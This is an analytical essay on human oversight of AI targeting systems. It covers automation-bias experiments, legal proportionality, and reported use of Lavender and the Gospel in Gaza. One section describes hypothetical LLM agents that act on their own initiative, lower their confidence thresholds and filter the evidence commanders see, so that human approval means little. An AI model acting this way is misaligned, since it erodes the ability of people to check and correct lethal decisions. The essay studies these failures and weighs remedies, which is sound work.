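The reasonable-commander standard does answer the critics' objection that a commander cannot inspect a model's parameters. A commander who relies on an informant is in much the same position, unable to inspect the informant's memory, and the law does not forbid relying on either source. But a sensible officer learns how often an informant has been right, and about what. The equivalent for software is an error rate tested in comparable conditions. A commander who has never asked for one has a weak claim to have acted reasonably, particularly if the army could easily have provided it.

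### Proportionality and the pull of numbers

Even a correctly identified target may be unlawful to attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive. Dorsey's HCSS note concerns this judgement of proportionality. She accepts that support tools can improve commanders' awareness of a situation and may sometimes protect civilians. But she worries that the tools encourage commanders to treat proportionality as a calculation, which she sees as part of a trend that began before machine learning.

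One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher-level approval. Suppose the cutoff is ten and the software predicts eight deaths for each of two strikes. One would kill a commander who is directing an attack that night, and the other a junior courier asleep at home. Both fall below the cutoff, so the same officer may approve both. The law could well permit the first and forbid the second, because what counts as excessive depends on the military advantage, which the cutoff does not reflect.

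Defenders of a cutoff can reply that it decides only who must approve a strike, and that the law itself requires an estimate of civilian harm. An officer would not show better judgement by refusing to count the people in a building. Dorsey's argument is more persuasive as a warning about how officers use the number. Someone under pressure may well take "below the limit" to mean "lawful". Legal argument cannot settle how strong this effect is in practice.

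Human Rights Watch makes a broader objection, that statistical inference is replacing qualitative judgement about whether a target is lawful, whether the harm would be excessive and which precautions are feasible. Statistics can help more with some of these questions than with others. Good statistics can be evidence about whether Christo belongs to the enemy force, which is a matter of fact, however hard to establish. But whether eight deaths are excessive is partly a matter of value, and there is no set of correct answers to train a model on. A model trained on past approvals would learn what commanders had been willing to approve. The objection is therefore much stronger against software that rates proportionality than against software that helps to identify a tank.

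According to the same briefing, a person can exercise judgement only with the necessary training, information, time and procedures. Without them, the officer applies legal rules to an account of events that he cannot check. Human Rights Watch concludes that operators who cannot perceive how unreliable an inference is cannot comply with the law. This seems too strong, since an officer often cannot tell from an informant's report that the informant is lying, and the usual remedy is to corroborate the report.

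Its account of opacity is more useful. Users may be unable to understand an output because the model has no readable reasoning, nobody told them what data went in, the supplier keeps the method secret, or they had no training or documentation. An army can fix much of this without changing the model, and if it has not tried, it has little basis for blaming the technology.

### When software selects the evidence

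Corroboration works only if the reviewer can reach evidence that the software has not already filtered. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues that AI agents make this impossible. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a series of steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, examines the results and continues until it has met its goal.

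In one of her examples, a commander believes that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks an agent in plain language which one. The agent could compare the camera feeds, detect a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes and return a probable answer with reasons. Older systems could not do this because programmers had to define in advance what the software should look for.

Davidovic identifies four features that make agents attractive for combining intelligence, and argues that each of them takes decisions away from people:

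- **Initiative.** The agent can send another sensor to look, or carry on without asking anyone. Having recorded that shade from trees once altered a vehicle's apparent colour, it might accept a lower level of confidence the next time.
- **Interpretation.** It reconciles conflicting reports. If radar gives a vehicle's speed as 45 miles an hour and a camera gives 38, the agent may treat the two readings as one vehicle.
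- **Goal-directedness.** It breaks an order such as keeping control of the air over a sector into smaller tasks and changes their priority as conditions change, so the commander's intention reaches the sensors in the agent's version.
- **Dynamic memory.** It stores earlier events and uses them later. It may rate a quiet area as dangerous because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush, and an observer who doesn't know this cannot easily tell insight from error.

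International discussions of autonomous weapons commonly call for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but there is little agreement on what the phrase means. Davidovic proposes a modest minimum, which is that somebody's judgement should be among the first things we mention when we explain why an army struck one target and not another. In practice, she says, the explanation lies mostly in the goals of the operation and the data used to pick out the target. If an AI agent has interpreted the goals and selected the data, the officer's approval explains very little about why that target was struck.

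She illustrates this with a prosecutor who charges an innocent man. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor made the decision and signed the papers, but to understand why the man was charged, we should look at what the officer left out.

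Davidovic considers three objections. The first is that developers and testers exercise judgement before anyone uses the system, and perhaps that is enough. She answers that an agent which keeps revising its tasks and memory can end up so far from their intentions that those intentions no longer explain the outcome. The second is that someone might supervise the agent while it works. She replies that it takes too many steps too quickly, so the supervisor would need another agent, and would then be judging whether the software was performing as expected, not the evidence about the target. The third is that a person still makes the final decision, which she answers with the example of the prosecutor.

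The example is convincing for a prosecutor who sees nothing else, but it is less clear that it shows something new about software. Commanders have always depended on staff to decide what to show them, and few people would say that this makes a commander's judgement empty. Davidovic could reply that selection by staff is still a human judgement, made by someone an investigator can question. That difference is real, but it matters more for responsibility than for whether the commander can catch an error. A prosecutor who can send her own investigator may find the missing video whether a person or software left it out.

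Her reply about supervision also seems too quick. People can't follow every step, but they can examine a random sample of finished cases in full, including the records that the agent discarded. If the agent omitted something decisive in one case in ten, a sample of 50 would contain at least one such case more than 99 per cent of the time. Such a review would reveal that the agent was unsafe, but it would not protect people in the cases outside the sample, so it cannot replace checks on individual targets.

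Davidovic says that the language model has to interpret even written instructions about when to consult a person. But engineers can put some limits outside the model, such as a program that blocks a nomination until an analyst has opened the original records. She recommends something similar, calling for parts of the system that no language model interprets. She also wants new testing methods, and warns governments against centring their safety policy on human approval where it can have no real effect. She considers a ban on these agents unrealistic.

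It is uncertain how far armies have gone in this direction. Davidovic discusses Lattice, a battle-management system from the American company Anduril, and finds no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. But the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for agents in work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic's argument does not cover every tool, since she accepts that human judgement can reduce the risks of object-recognition software.

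### Judgement as a limited resource

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, are more optimistic about what people can do with software whose workings they cannot see. In their example, a system flags an unarmed man as a threat. An officer watches the video, sees that he has no weapon and takes no action, without needing to know why the system made the mistake. But the example depends on video being able to show whether a man is armed, and a video of Christo walking down the street would not show whether he had joined an armed group.

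Wood and Rebera draw on virtue ethics, which explains right action through a person's character and practical wisdom instead of through rules. An experienced officer may notice something that matters without having a rule for it, for instance that an enemy soldier who may lawfully be shot is taking a bath. Wood and Rebera think officers can learn to apply the same sensitivity to the software, much as a handler who gets to know an animal can sense when it is confused.

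A handler, however, soon finds out whether the dog was right, while a targeting officer may never learn who was in the building. Without that feedback, familiarity with a system can make the officer more confident without making them more skilled. Wood and Rebera themselves note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, after which the officer has to learn a different one.

Their most original proposal is to treat judgement as something people use up. Tired or overloaded officers decide badly, so a commander should consider an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgement before the important decisions were over. By default, she should leave it off and rely on people or on software whose workings are clear. They describe a commander who can manage the present threat but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She might then give the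 system a narrow task, such as launching interceptors at incoming missiles, or part of the analysis of surveillance data.

This is a much stricter rule than armies seem to follow, since they buy these tools mainly for speed and scale. Wood and Rebera add that a commander who has delegated properly should finish the day with almost no judgement left, because any remainder shows that she delegated too much. That seems unwise in a war, where she may need the remainder to deal with a surprise. Exhausted people are also bad at judging how exhausted they are. Wood and Rebera answer partly that superiors should know their subordinates and take decisions away from those unfit to make them. They do not test whether officers trained in this way catch more errors.

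The overloaded commander might delegate missile interception or the sorting of surveillance data, and these tasks are very different. Intercepting a missile doesn't require inferring its allegiance from telephone contacts, and a crew can often restrict interceptors to a particular area and type of object. Davidovic worries about the sorting of surveillance data, because whoever does it determines what the commander will later judge. If she delegates it to save her judgement for later decisions, the software may already have largely made those decisions. She can reduce that risk by keeping some analysts on the unfiltered sources, but she has to reserve them before the crisis, because the shortage of attention that justifies switching the system on also leaves fewer people to check it.

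## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

Several researchers have measured how well people review a machine's advice. In most of their experiments, participants judge a picture or a file, receive a recommendation and then make a final decision. If the researchers know the right answer, they can count how often the advice led a participant to a wrong decision.

Reviewers can make two opposite errors. Automation bias leads them to accept a machine's wrong advice, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject its advice even when they have good reason to think it more reliable than their own judgement. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would show no automation bias, so a low rate of one error means little unless the rate of the other is also known.

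### Random advice about a missile strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 civilians in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight images of places for about two-thirds of a second each. Four carried a symbol for enemy fighters and four a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its assessment, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

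The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot's introduction included a warning that the robot could be wrong, but nobody told participants that its opinions were random.

| Experiment | Correct at first | Reversed when the robot disagreed | Correct after the robot disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 72.1% | 58.3% | 53.8% |
| Online | 65.0% | 67.3% | 41.3% |

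When the robot agreed with participants, they kept their answer about 98 per cent of the time. Since it agreed in half the rounds, the loss of accuracy over the whole experiment was about half as large as the table suggests. Advice that contained no information still reduced accuracy considerably, by roughly 9 points in the laboratory and 12 online.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants in the laboratory deferred to a projected robot about as often as to one in the room. Online participants reversed their decisions in 68 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid that spoke and gestured, and in 65 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box, which is closer to what a targeting officer sees.

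It is tempting to conclude that the participants were foolish, but many of them probably reasoned quite well from a false belief. The online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Suppose someone who is right 65 per cent of the time believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, and that the two make mistakes independently. When they disagree, the probability that the person is right is

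0.65 × 0.2 / (0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.8) ≈ 0.32

so switching is the sensible choice. The error was to assume, without any evidence, that the robot was good at the task. Participants never found out whether an answer had been correct, so they could not discover their mistake. Targeting officers are often in the same position.

Participants deferred to the machine mostly when they were unsure. In the laboratory, those who kept their initial judgement had an average starting confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who reversed it. Participants were also less willing to reverse a judgement that the target was civilian than one that it was an enemy.

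Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedure. Participants had to rely on their memory of a symbol they could not view again, while an analyst can usually reopen a file. But the experiment is a fair model of a reviewer who has a recommendation, a vague impression and no way to check either.

### Identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a larger experiment, in which participants could check suggestions against what they saw. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion and could change their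 answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an algorithm or a human analyst, whether that algorithm or analyst had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the suggestion was correct.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on the algorithm to rise and then fall as people learned more about AI. They combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index of AI background. The estimated probability of a person switching their answer after the algorithm's advice was 20 per cent at the lowest scores, 25 per cent in the middle of the range and 16 per cent at the top. Their explanation is that people with no background are wary, people with a little overestimate what they know, and people with more understand AI's limits.

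The pattern fits that explanation, but the differences are small, and the top of the curve is uncertain because only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. More importantly, the curve shows how often people changed their minds, not how often they were wrong to do so. Switching after correct advice fixes a mistake, so the low rate among the best-informed could reflect either good judgement or stubbornness.

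People switched answers more often when the aircraft was harder to identify, and less often if they had done well in practice. An extensively tested human analyst persuaded more people than an equally tested algorithm, but when both were still being tested, the algorithm persuaded more.

### The same task at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could confirm the right answer by looking carefully.

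The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm much less often than the civilians did. After adjusting for differences such as age and AI background, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it in 8.3 per cent of the rounds with wrong advice, and civilians in 18.2 per cent. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which count the same kind of mistake as a share of a larger set of rounds that includes those with correct advice.

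Either military education or skill at the task may explain the difference. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who cannot do the task have little reason to resist advice. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of ability. The cadets were also volunteers who received a small course bonus, and they took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more common.

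Kahn and colleagues report that both groups also rejected correct advice, in about 44 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45 per cent for civilians. They conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The cadets' figure is probably too high. They completed 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an algorithm, so about 524 rounds should have included its advice. The analysis contains 516, nearly all of them, so it appears to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet, although the paper describes a narrower selection. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

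The cadets switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when told that it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference. Armies want officers to respond to test results in this way, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. Officers who trust a system because someone has called it well tested depend on that person's honesty and on the quality of the tests.

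### Trainee officers with a weapon on screen

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used more realistic material in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* In 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watched 12 short videos in which a stranger approached or passed a friendly soldier. The trainees controlled a crosshair with a mouse and could shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some videos had labels on the objects, like those image-recognition software produces. The labels were correct in some of these videos and wrong in others.

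Neither kind of label had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they saw for themselves. The trainees had also been told beforehand that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Wrong labels did no measurable harm, which seems reassuring about automation bias, but the trainees' own visual judgments were not especially reliable. In one set of videos, they made the right decision far less often when the stranger carried a camera than when the stranger carried a rifle. The right decision with a camera was to hold fire, so these errors were shots at someone who posed no threat. Correct labels might have prevented some of them, but the trainees did no better with correct labels than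 with no labels.

### Approving strikes in Israel

*Black Box Warfare*, by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026), comes closest to testing the disputed tools. According to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

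This study is important evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically defer to machines. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeated the claim so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom untested, and he is right to ask for evidence. He stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

However, a preference for human sources does not show that reviewers catch errors. If participants approved 90 per cent of wrong recommendations from officers and 80 per cent of those from software, they would be averse to the software but still miss most of its mistakes. Measuring how well they review would require comparing how often they approve good and bad recommendations from the same source.

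For the same reason, it is unclear whether the extra detail is an improvement. The abstract presents it as one because it reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. Fewer refusals are welcome if the recommendations are sound, but if they are not, an explanation that makes officers as willing to trust software as they are to trust a colleague could lead to more mistaken strikes.

### Advice on a question without a right answer

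Officers review some questions of value, such as how many civilian deaths a target justifies. In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues' *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command simulation. They then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the civilians led to four million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the soldiers led to six million.

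After their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. These were 20 of the 41 advised by the robot and 10 of the 21 advised by the human, almost the same proportion. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their choice again. About half returned to their original choice.

No group answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. They may also have treated the exercise as a discussion and tried out each argument in turn. But if a recommendation can change officers' judgements of civilian harm this easily, the order in which software presents considerations could affect which strikes they approve. Such an effect would be hard to detect afterwards because there is no correct answer to compare their decisions with.

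### Warnings, explanations and other remedies

A general warning that a tool makes mistakes seems to achieve little. Holbrook and colleagues' participants still gave way to random opinions after receiving one, and the Australian trainees, who were also warned, made no measurable use of the labels, including the correct ones. Such a warning may change how much people trust a tool overall, but it doesn't help them tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

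In principle, explanations could do this. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which easily understood explanations reduced over-reliance. That research assumes that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so they check more when an explanation makes checking easier. On that view, the best explanation for Christo's analyst would be a list of the six calls with a way to look up each number. A fluent paragraph about why Christo scored seven would add to the analyst's reading without providing anything to check it against.

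Longer analyses have not reliably helped. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested whether analyses written by a language model improved people's use of an AI's predictions about incomes and reoffending. Participants who saw the analyses, either one after another or together, were no more accurate than those who saw none, and they did not rely on the AI more appropriately. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which overly simple or overly demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely.

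Another proposal is to ask for the person's judgement before showing the machine's prediction. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reports experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. Their performance fell steeply when the AI's prediction was wrong. The paper cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on a wrong prediction if they decide first and receive it as a second opinion.

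Having reviewers answer before they see the machine's recommendation may help, but it is clearly not sufficient. Everyone in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments answered before the robot did, and most still changed their answer when it disagreed. Recording first answers would also let an army see how often its reviewers abandon their own judgement and, when the truth later emerges, how often they were right to do so.

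Interface designers can also slow people down by requiring a period of thought before the advice appears or by showing it only on request. Holbrook and colleagues recommend testing both methods in life-or-death decisions, and cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that encouraged analytical thinking reduced over-reliance. The participants in that experiment were planning healthy meals, and someone with a quota of targets and more files waiting has much more reason than they did to click through a compulsory pause.

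The evidence for training comes mainly from West Point cadets who were not randomly assigned to it. Training might also be less effective when people are tired. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), participants searched for undersea threats with and without software that marked possible targets. Fatigue did not reduce their detection rate with the software, but it made them more confident in their false alarms. A commander who asks a tired analyst how sure they are may therefore get a misleading answer.

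### When a person and a tool do better together

Meyer's (2024) review of decision support in *Doing AI* describes a fairly consistent finding that a person using the software does no better than the person or the software alone, whichever is better. Users who know little can do worse with support than the software would do by itself, and experts gain little from it.

The earlier example of a tool with 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations shows why. Suppose a reviewer judges each case correctly 80 per cent of the time, and her mistakes are independent of the tool's. If she rejects every recommendation she disagrees with, she stops 80 of the 100 wrong ones but also 180 of the 900 correct ones. With the 20 wrong ones she accepts, that makes 200 mistakes, twice as many as the tool makes alone. To improve on the tool's overall accuracy, she would have to recognise the disagreements in which she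 is more likely to be right.

But overall accuracy is the wrong measure if a mistaken strike is much worse than a missed target. In the example, the reviewer reduces mistaken strikes from 100 to 20. Defenders of human review can therefore accept Meyer's finding and still argue that a less accurate person should be able to veto a more accurate machine's recommendations.

If the reviewer gave way to the machine in 60 per cent of disagreements, roughly as often as Holbrook and colleagues' participants did, she would stop only 32 of the 100 wrong recommendations instead of 80. She would also reject fewer correct ones, 72 instead of 180. Together, she and the machine would make fewer mistakes in total, 140 instead of 200, but 68 mistaken strikes would go ahead instead of 20. An army that judged its reviewers by their overall accuracy could therefore reward them for giving way.

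Tools seem most useful when the task is hard. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people sorted shapes into categories, and the benefit of automated advice was evident on difficult tasks. But people also have difficulty noticing wrong advice on hard tasks. Horowitz and Kahn's participants likewise changed their answers more often as the aircraft became harder to see. Human review may therefore protect civilians least in hard cases, which are also where an army most wants a tool.

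### Simulated and real stakes

No lives depended on the answers in these experiments. People might check more carefully when lives are at risk, and the face-matching study suggests that participants may agree with an AI partly because mistakes have no consequences for them. But people might also check less carefully after ten hours on shift, with a superior waiting and no researcher watching.

The experiments also presented errors at an unrealistically high rate. The robot's opinions were random, and the aircraft advice was wrong about half the time. A tool in service should be wrong much less often, so a reviewer who has approved many good recommendations in a row may not look closely enough at the next one to catch an error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate tools than with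 tools whose accuracy varied.

Most evidence from real operations comes from accidents, some involving too much reliance on automation and others too little. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automated identification, and an established practice of leaving the system on automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite error in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian. These cases show that both errors can kill, but not which is more common. Civilian medicine has better data on everyday use. Meyer cites a review of clinical studies in which practitioners used the available decision support only 34 per cent of the times they could have, although declining to use a tool is different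 from rejecting its advice.

### Which version of the human-judgement reply survives

The experiments weaken the claim that a person's authorisation is itself a safeguard. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments knew that they had full authority over every missile and that the robot could be wrong, yet they reversed most of the judgements that its random opinions contradicted.

The experiments give more support to the claim that people can corroborate an output. Cadets who could compare an aircraft's tail with a guide seldom followed wrong advice, and wrong labels had no measurable effect on trainees who could watch the video themselves. These results are encouraging for targets a reviewer can see, such as rocket launchers, but much less so for membership scores like Christo's.

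These studies give little support to defenders' claim that people make fewer mistakes with a tool than without one. The Australian trainees did no better with correct labels, and the undersea software did not improve detection among people who were alert. Some tools surely help, as the shape-sorting results suggest, but an army would have to show this for its own tool, with its own officers and on the targets they review.

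The legal reply is also harder to defend without such a test. A reasonable commander can rely on reviewers, but these results give her reason to ask how many errors they catch. An army could measure this by occasionally adding recommendations it knows to be wrong to the reviewers' ordinary work and, if they approve one, cancelling it before an order reaches a weapon. If reviewers stopped nine in ten of these, the commander would have good reason to rely on them, but if they stopped two in ten, she could no longer reasonably treat their approval as verification.

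## Reported use in Gaza

Nobody outside the Israeli military has seen test results of that kind for the tools it used in Gaza. The public evidence is mainly officers' statements to journalists, the military's descriptions of its own procedures, some talks and writings by Israeli officers, and data that the military apparently put online by mistake.

The most detailed account is *‘Lavender’* by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) presents a larger New York Times investigation. Its reporters reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them also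 unnamed.

### Buildings, people and homes

The Gospel suggests buildings and other objects as targets. According to Kingsley, it can cross-reference phone conversations, satellite images and mobile phone signals. Human Rights Watch, relying on media reports, says the system's outputs include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are large civilian buildings attacked for their psychological effect. A suspected militant's home is listed because of a judgement about that person, so the Gospel could repeat any mistake in that judgement.

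The two sides mostly agree that the tools made targeting faster. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. It also reports that the military said AI was helping it select many of these targets and reduce civilian casualties. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

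Lavender marks people as potential targets, and Where's Daddy alerts officers when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this tracking function but could not confirm any other technical details.

### How Lavender reportedly scores people

Abraham's sources say that Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost every one of them from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It was trained to identify members using data on known operatives.

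The exact inputs are not public. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine". The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, suggests that facial recognition may be another input. Facial recognition could help establish who a man is, but not whether he belongs to an armed group.

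In a February 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, and identifies its method as positive-unlabelled learning. Instead of labelled examples of both members and non-members, the army has a list of known operatives and a much larger population without labels, which includes operatives it has not discovered. The program can therefore learn only how likely someone with record *x* is to be on the list. If *c* is the share of all operatives whom the army has listed, and those on the list are a random sample of all operatives, then

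P(operative | *x*) = P(listed | *x*) / *c*

Suppose 20 of every 100 people with a certain pattern of calls are on the army's list of operatives. Someone with that pattern has an 80 per cent probability of being an operative if the army has listed a quarter of all operatives, and a 40 per cent probability if it has listed half. The army has to estimate this share, *c*, without being able to count the operatives it has missed.

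The list was probably not a random sample either. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If so, the known operatives would have been mostly more senior men, and the software would have used their habits to look for junior ones. Human Rights Watch says that applying this technique to a large population relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That is too harsh a description of the method, which can work when its assumptions hold, but there is little reason to think they held here.

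The training labels may also have been wrong. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the examples of operatives included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Software trained this way would tend to give high ratings to other people who communicate like rescue workers.

### The 10 per cent error rate

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved general use of Lavender's lists. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. If the same error rate applied to all of them, it marked 3,700 wrongly. Nobody has reported how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

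The sample came from people Lavender had already marked, so the 10 per cent is a share of marked people and corresponds to a precision of 90 per cent. The sample also seems large enough, because with 300 cases chance would rarely shift the result by more than three or four percentage points.

The checkers' standard for a correct match is a bigger problem. They presumably compared the names with intelligence files, which may have contained the same mistakes as the training data. Affiliation with Hamas is also much broader than membership of its military wing, because Hamas ran Gaza's government and police. B. took the 10 per cent to be people outside the military wing. But if the checkers counted a police officer as a correct match, more than 10 per cent of the marked people were not fighters.

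The threshold also changed. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings, under constant pressure from superiors to find more. When the army defined an operative more broadly, the software began to propose police officers and civil defence staff. Accuracy measured at one threshold is a poor guide to accuracy among people added at a lower one. No check at a lower threshold has become public, so the figures in this example are invented. If the first 20,000 names were 90 per cent correct and the next 17,000 only 60 per cent correct, the whole list would be about 76 per cent correct.

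The sources said that for suspected junior operatives, officers only had to check that the person was male before the assessment of civilian harm, and they could do this by listening to his voice. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. "I had zero added value as a human," he said, apart from being a stamp of approval.

B. nevertheless defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is serious because grief and anger can also lead to wrongful killings. But he does not say in his account how often such soldiers were wrong when they chose targets without Lavender.

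### From a name to a house

Most of the mistakes B. described arose because an operative had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. The army then bombed that person at home with his family. Checking whether the operative belonged to Hamas would not catch this error, because he was correctly identified but someone else had his phone. The 10 per cent figure may therefore leave out what B. considered the most common mistake.

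Delays caused other errors. One source described a target who was at home at eight in the evening. By the time the air force bombed the building at three in the morning, he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were inside. Kingsley reports a similar case from mid-November 2023, in which the target was a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad. Officers had last checked his location seven hours before the strike. The strike killed two women, and he survived because he had left.

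Errors at successive steps compound. Suppose 90 per cent of the names are right, 90 per cent of the phones are with their owners, and 90 per cent of the targets are still at home when the bomb falls. If these errors are independent, about 73 strikes in 100 would hit a house with the intended operative inside.

Officers could also add people to the tracking system with little oversight. One told Abraham that he had entered about 1,200 new targets on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

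### Where the military's account differs

In its full reply to the Guardian, the IDF calls Lavender "simply a database" and denies that there was any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In its longer statement, the IDF says that no tool may be the sole basis for a target, that it regularly updates and verifies Lavender's data, and that commanders must assess each strike individually rather than approve strikes by category. Neither statement gives an error rate.

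| Question | Abraham's sources | IDF | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender produce? | A rating from 1 to 100 | Cross-referenced intelligence, not a prediction | Software specifications and copies of what analysts saw |
| What must an analyst check? | For junior suspects, only that the target is male | Whether the target meets the legal definition | Orders from October 2023 and logs of the files analysts opened |
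| How do officers assess civilian harm? | By a fixed limit of 15 or 20 deaths per junior operative | Individually for each strike | Written assessments with the time of each |

The head of Unit 8200's AI centre, as well as the unnamed officers, described the use of ratings. In his lecture, he said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." This is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement that it does not use AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. The military might have stopped using the tool he described by 2024. Or another program might calculate the ratings and Lavender might store them. Lavender would then be a database, but analysts would still be relying on predictions.

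The IDF's and the officers' accounts of checking may both be accurate, because the IDF describes its directives and the officers describe what they did. At least eight officers told the New York Times that verification varied between units. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough. The IDF denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

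It is still unclear whether commanders approved the shortcut or failed to stop it. Logs of rejected names would help to answer this. If about one name in ten was wrong and analysts rejected almost none, they were not examining the evidence independently, whatever the directives required. Such checking is essential because, as the IDF itself insists, Lavender is "not a list of confirmed military operatives".

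Kingsley reports that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Reporters verified military orders with officers who knew their contents. The IDF acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but said it still followed the law. The order does not disprove the IDF's account, because an officer can stay within the limit and still assess each strike individually. The written assessments would show whether officers weighed the value of each target or only checked that the estimated civilian harm was within the limit.

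### What the officers' testimony can establish

Officers are good witnesses to what their superiors told them, what appeared on their screens and how long they spent on each name. Several described their own actions in ways that reflect badly on them, so they are less likely to have made up their accounts. But some might prefer to blame a machine or an order for decisions they now regret, and officers who speak to journalists may not be typical.

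Reports in different newspapers may rely on the same witnesses. Fortune notes that +972 shared its accounts with the Guardian. The New York Times interviews are better corroboration because they involved many more people, although some of Abraham's sources may have been among them.

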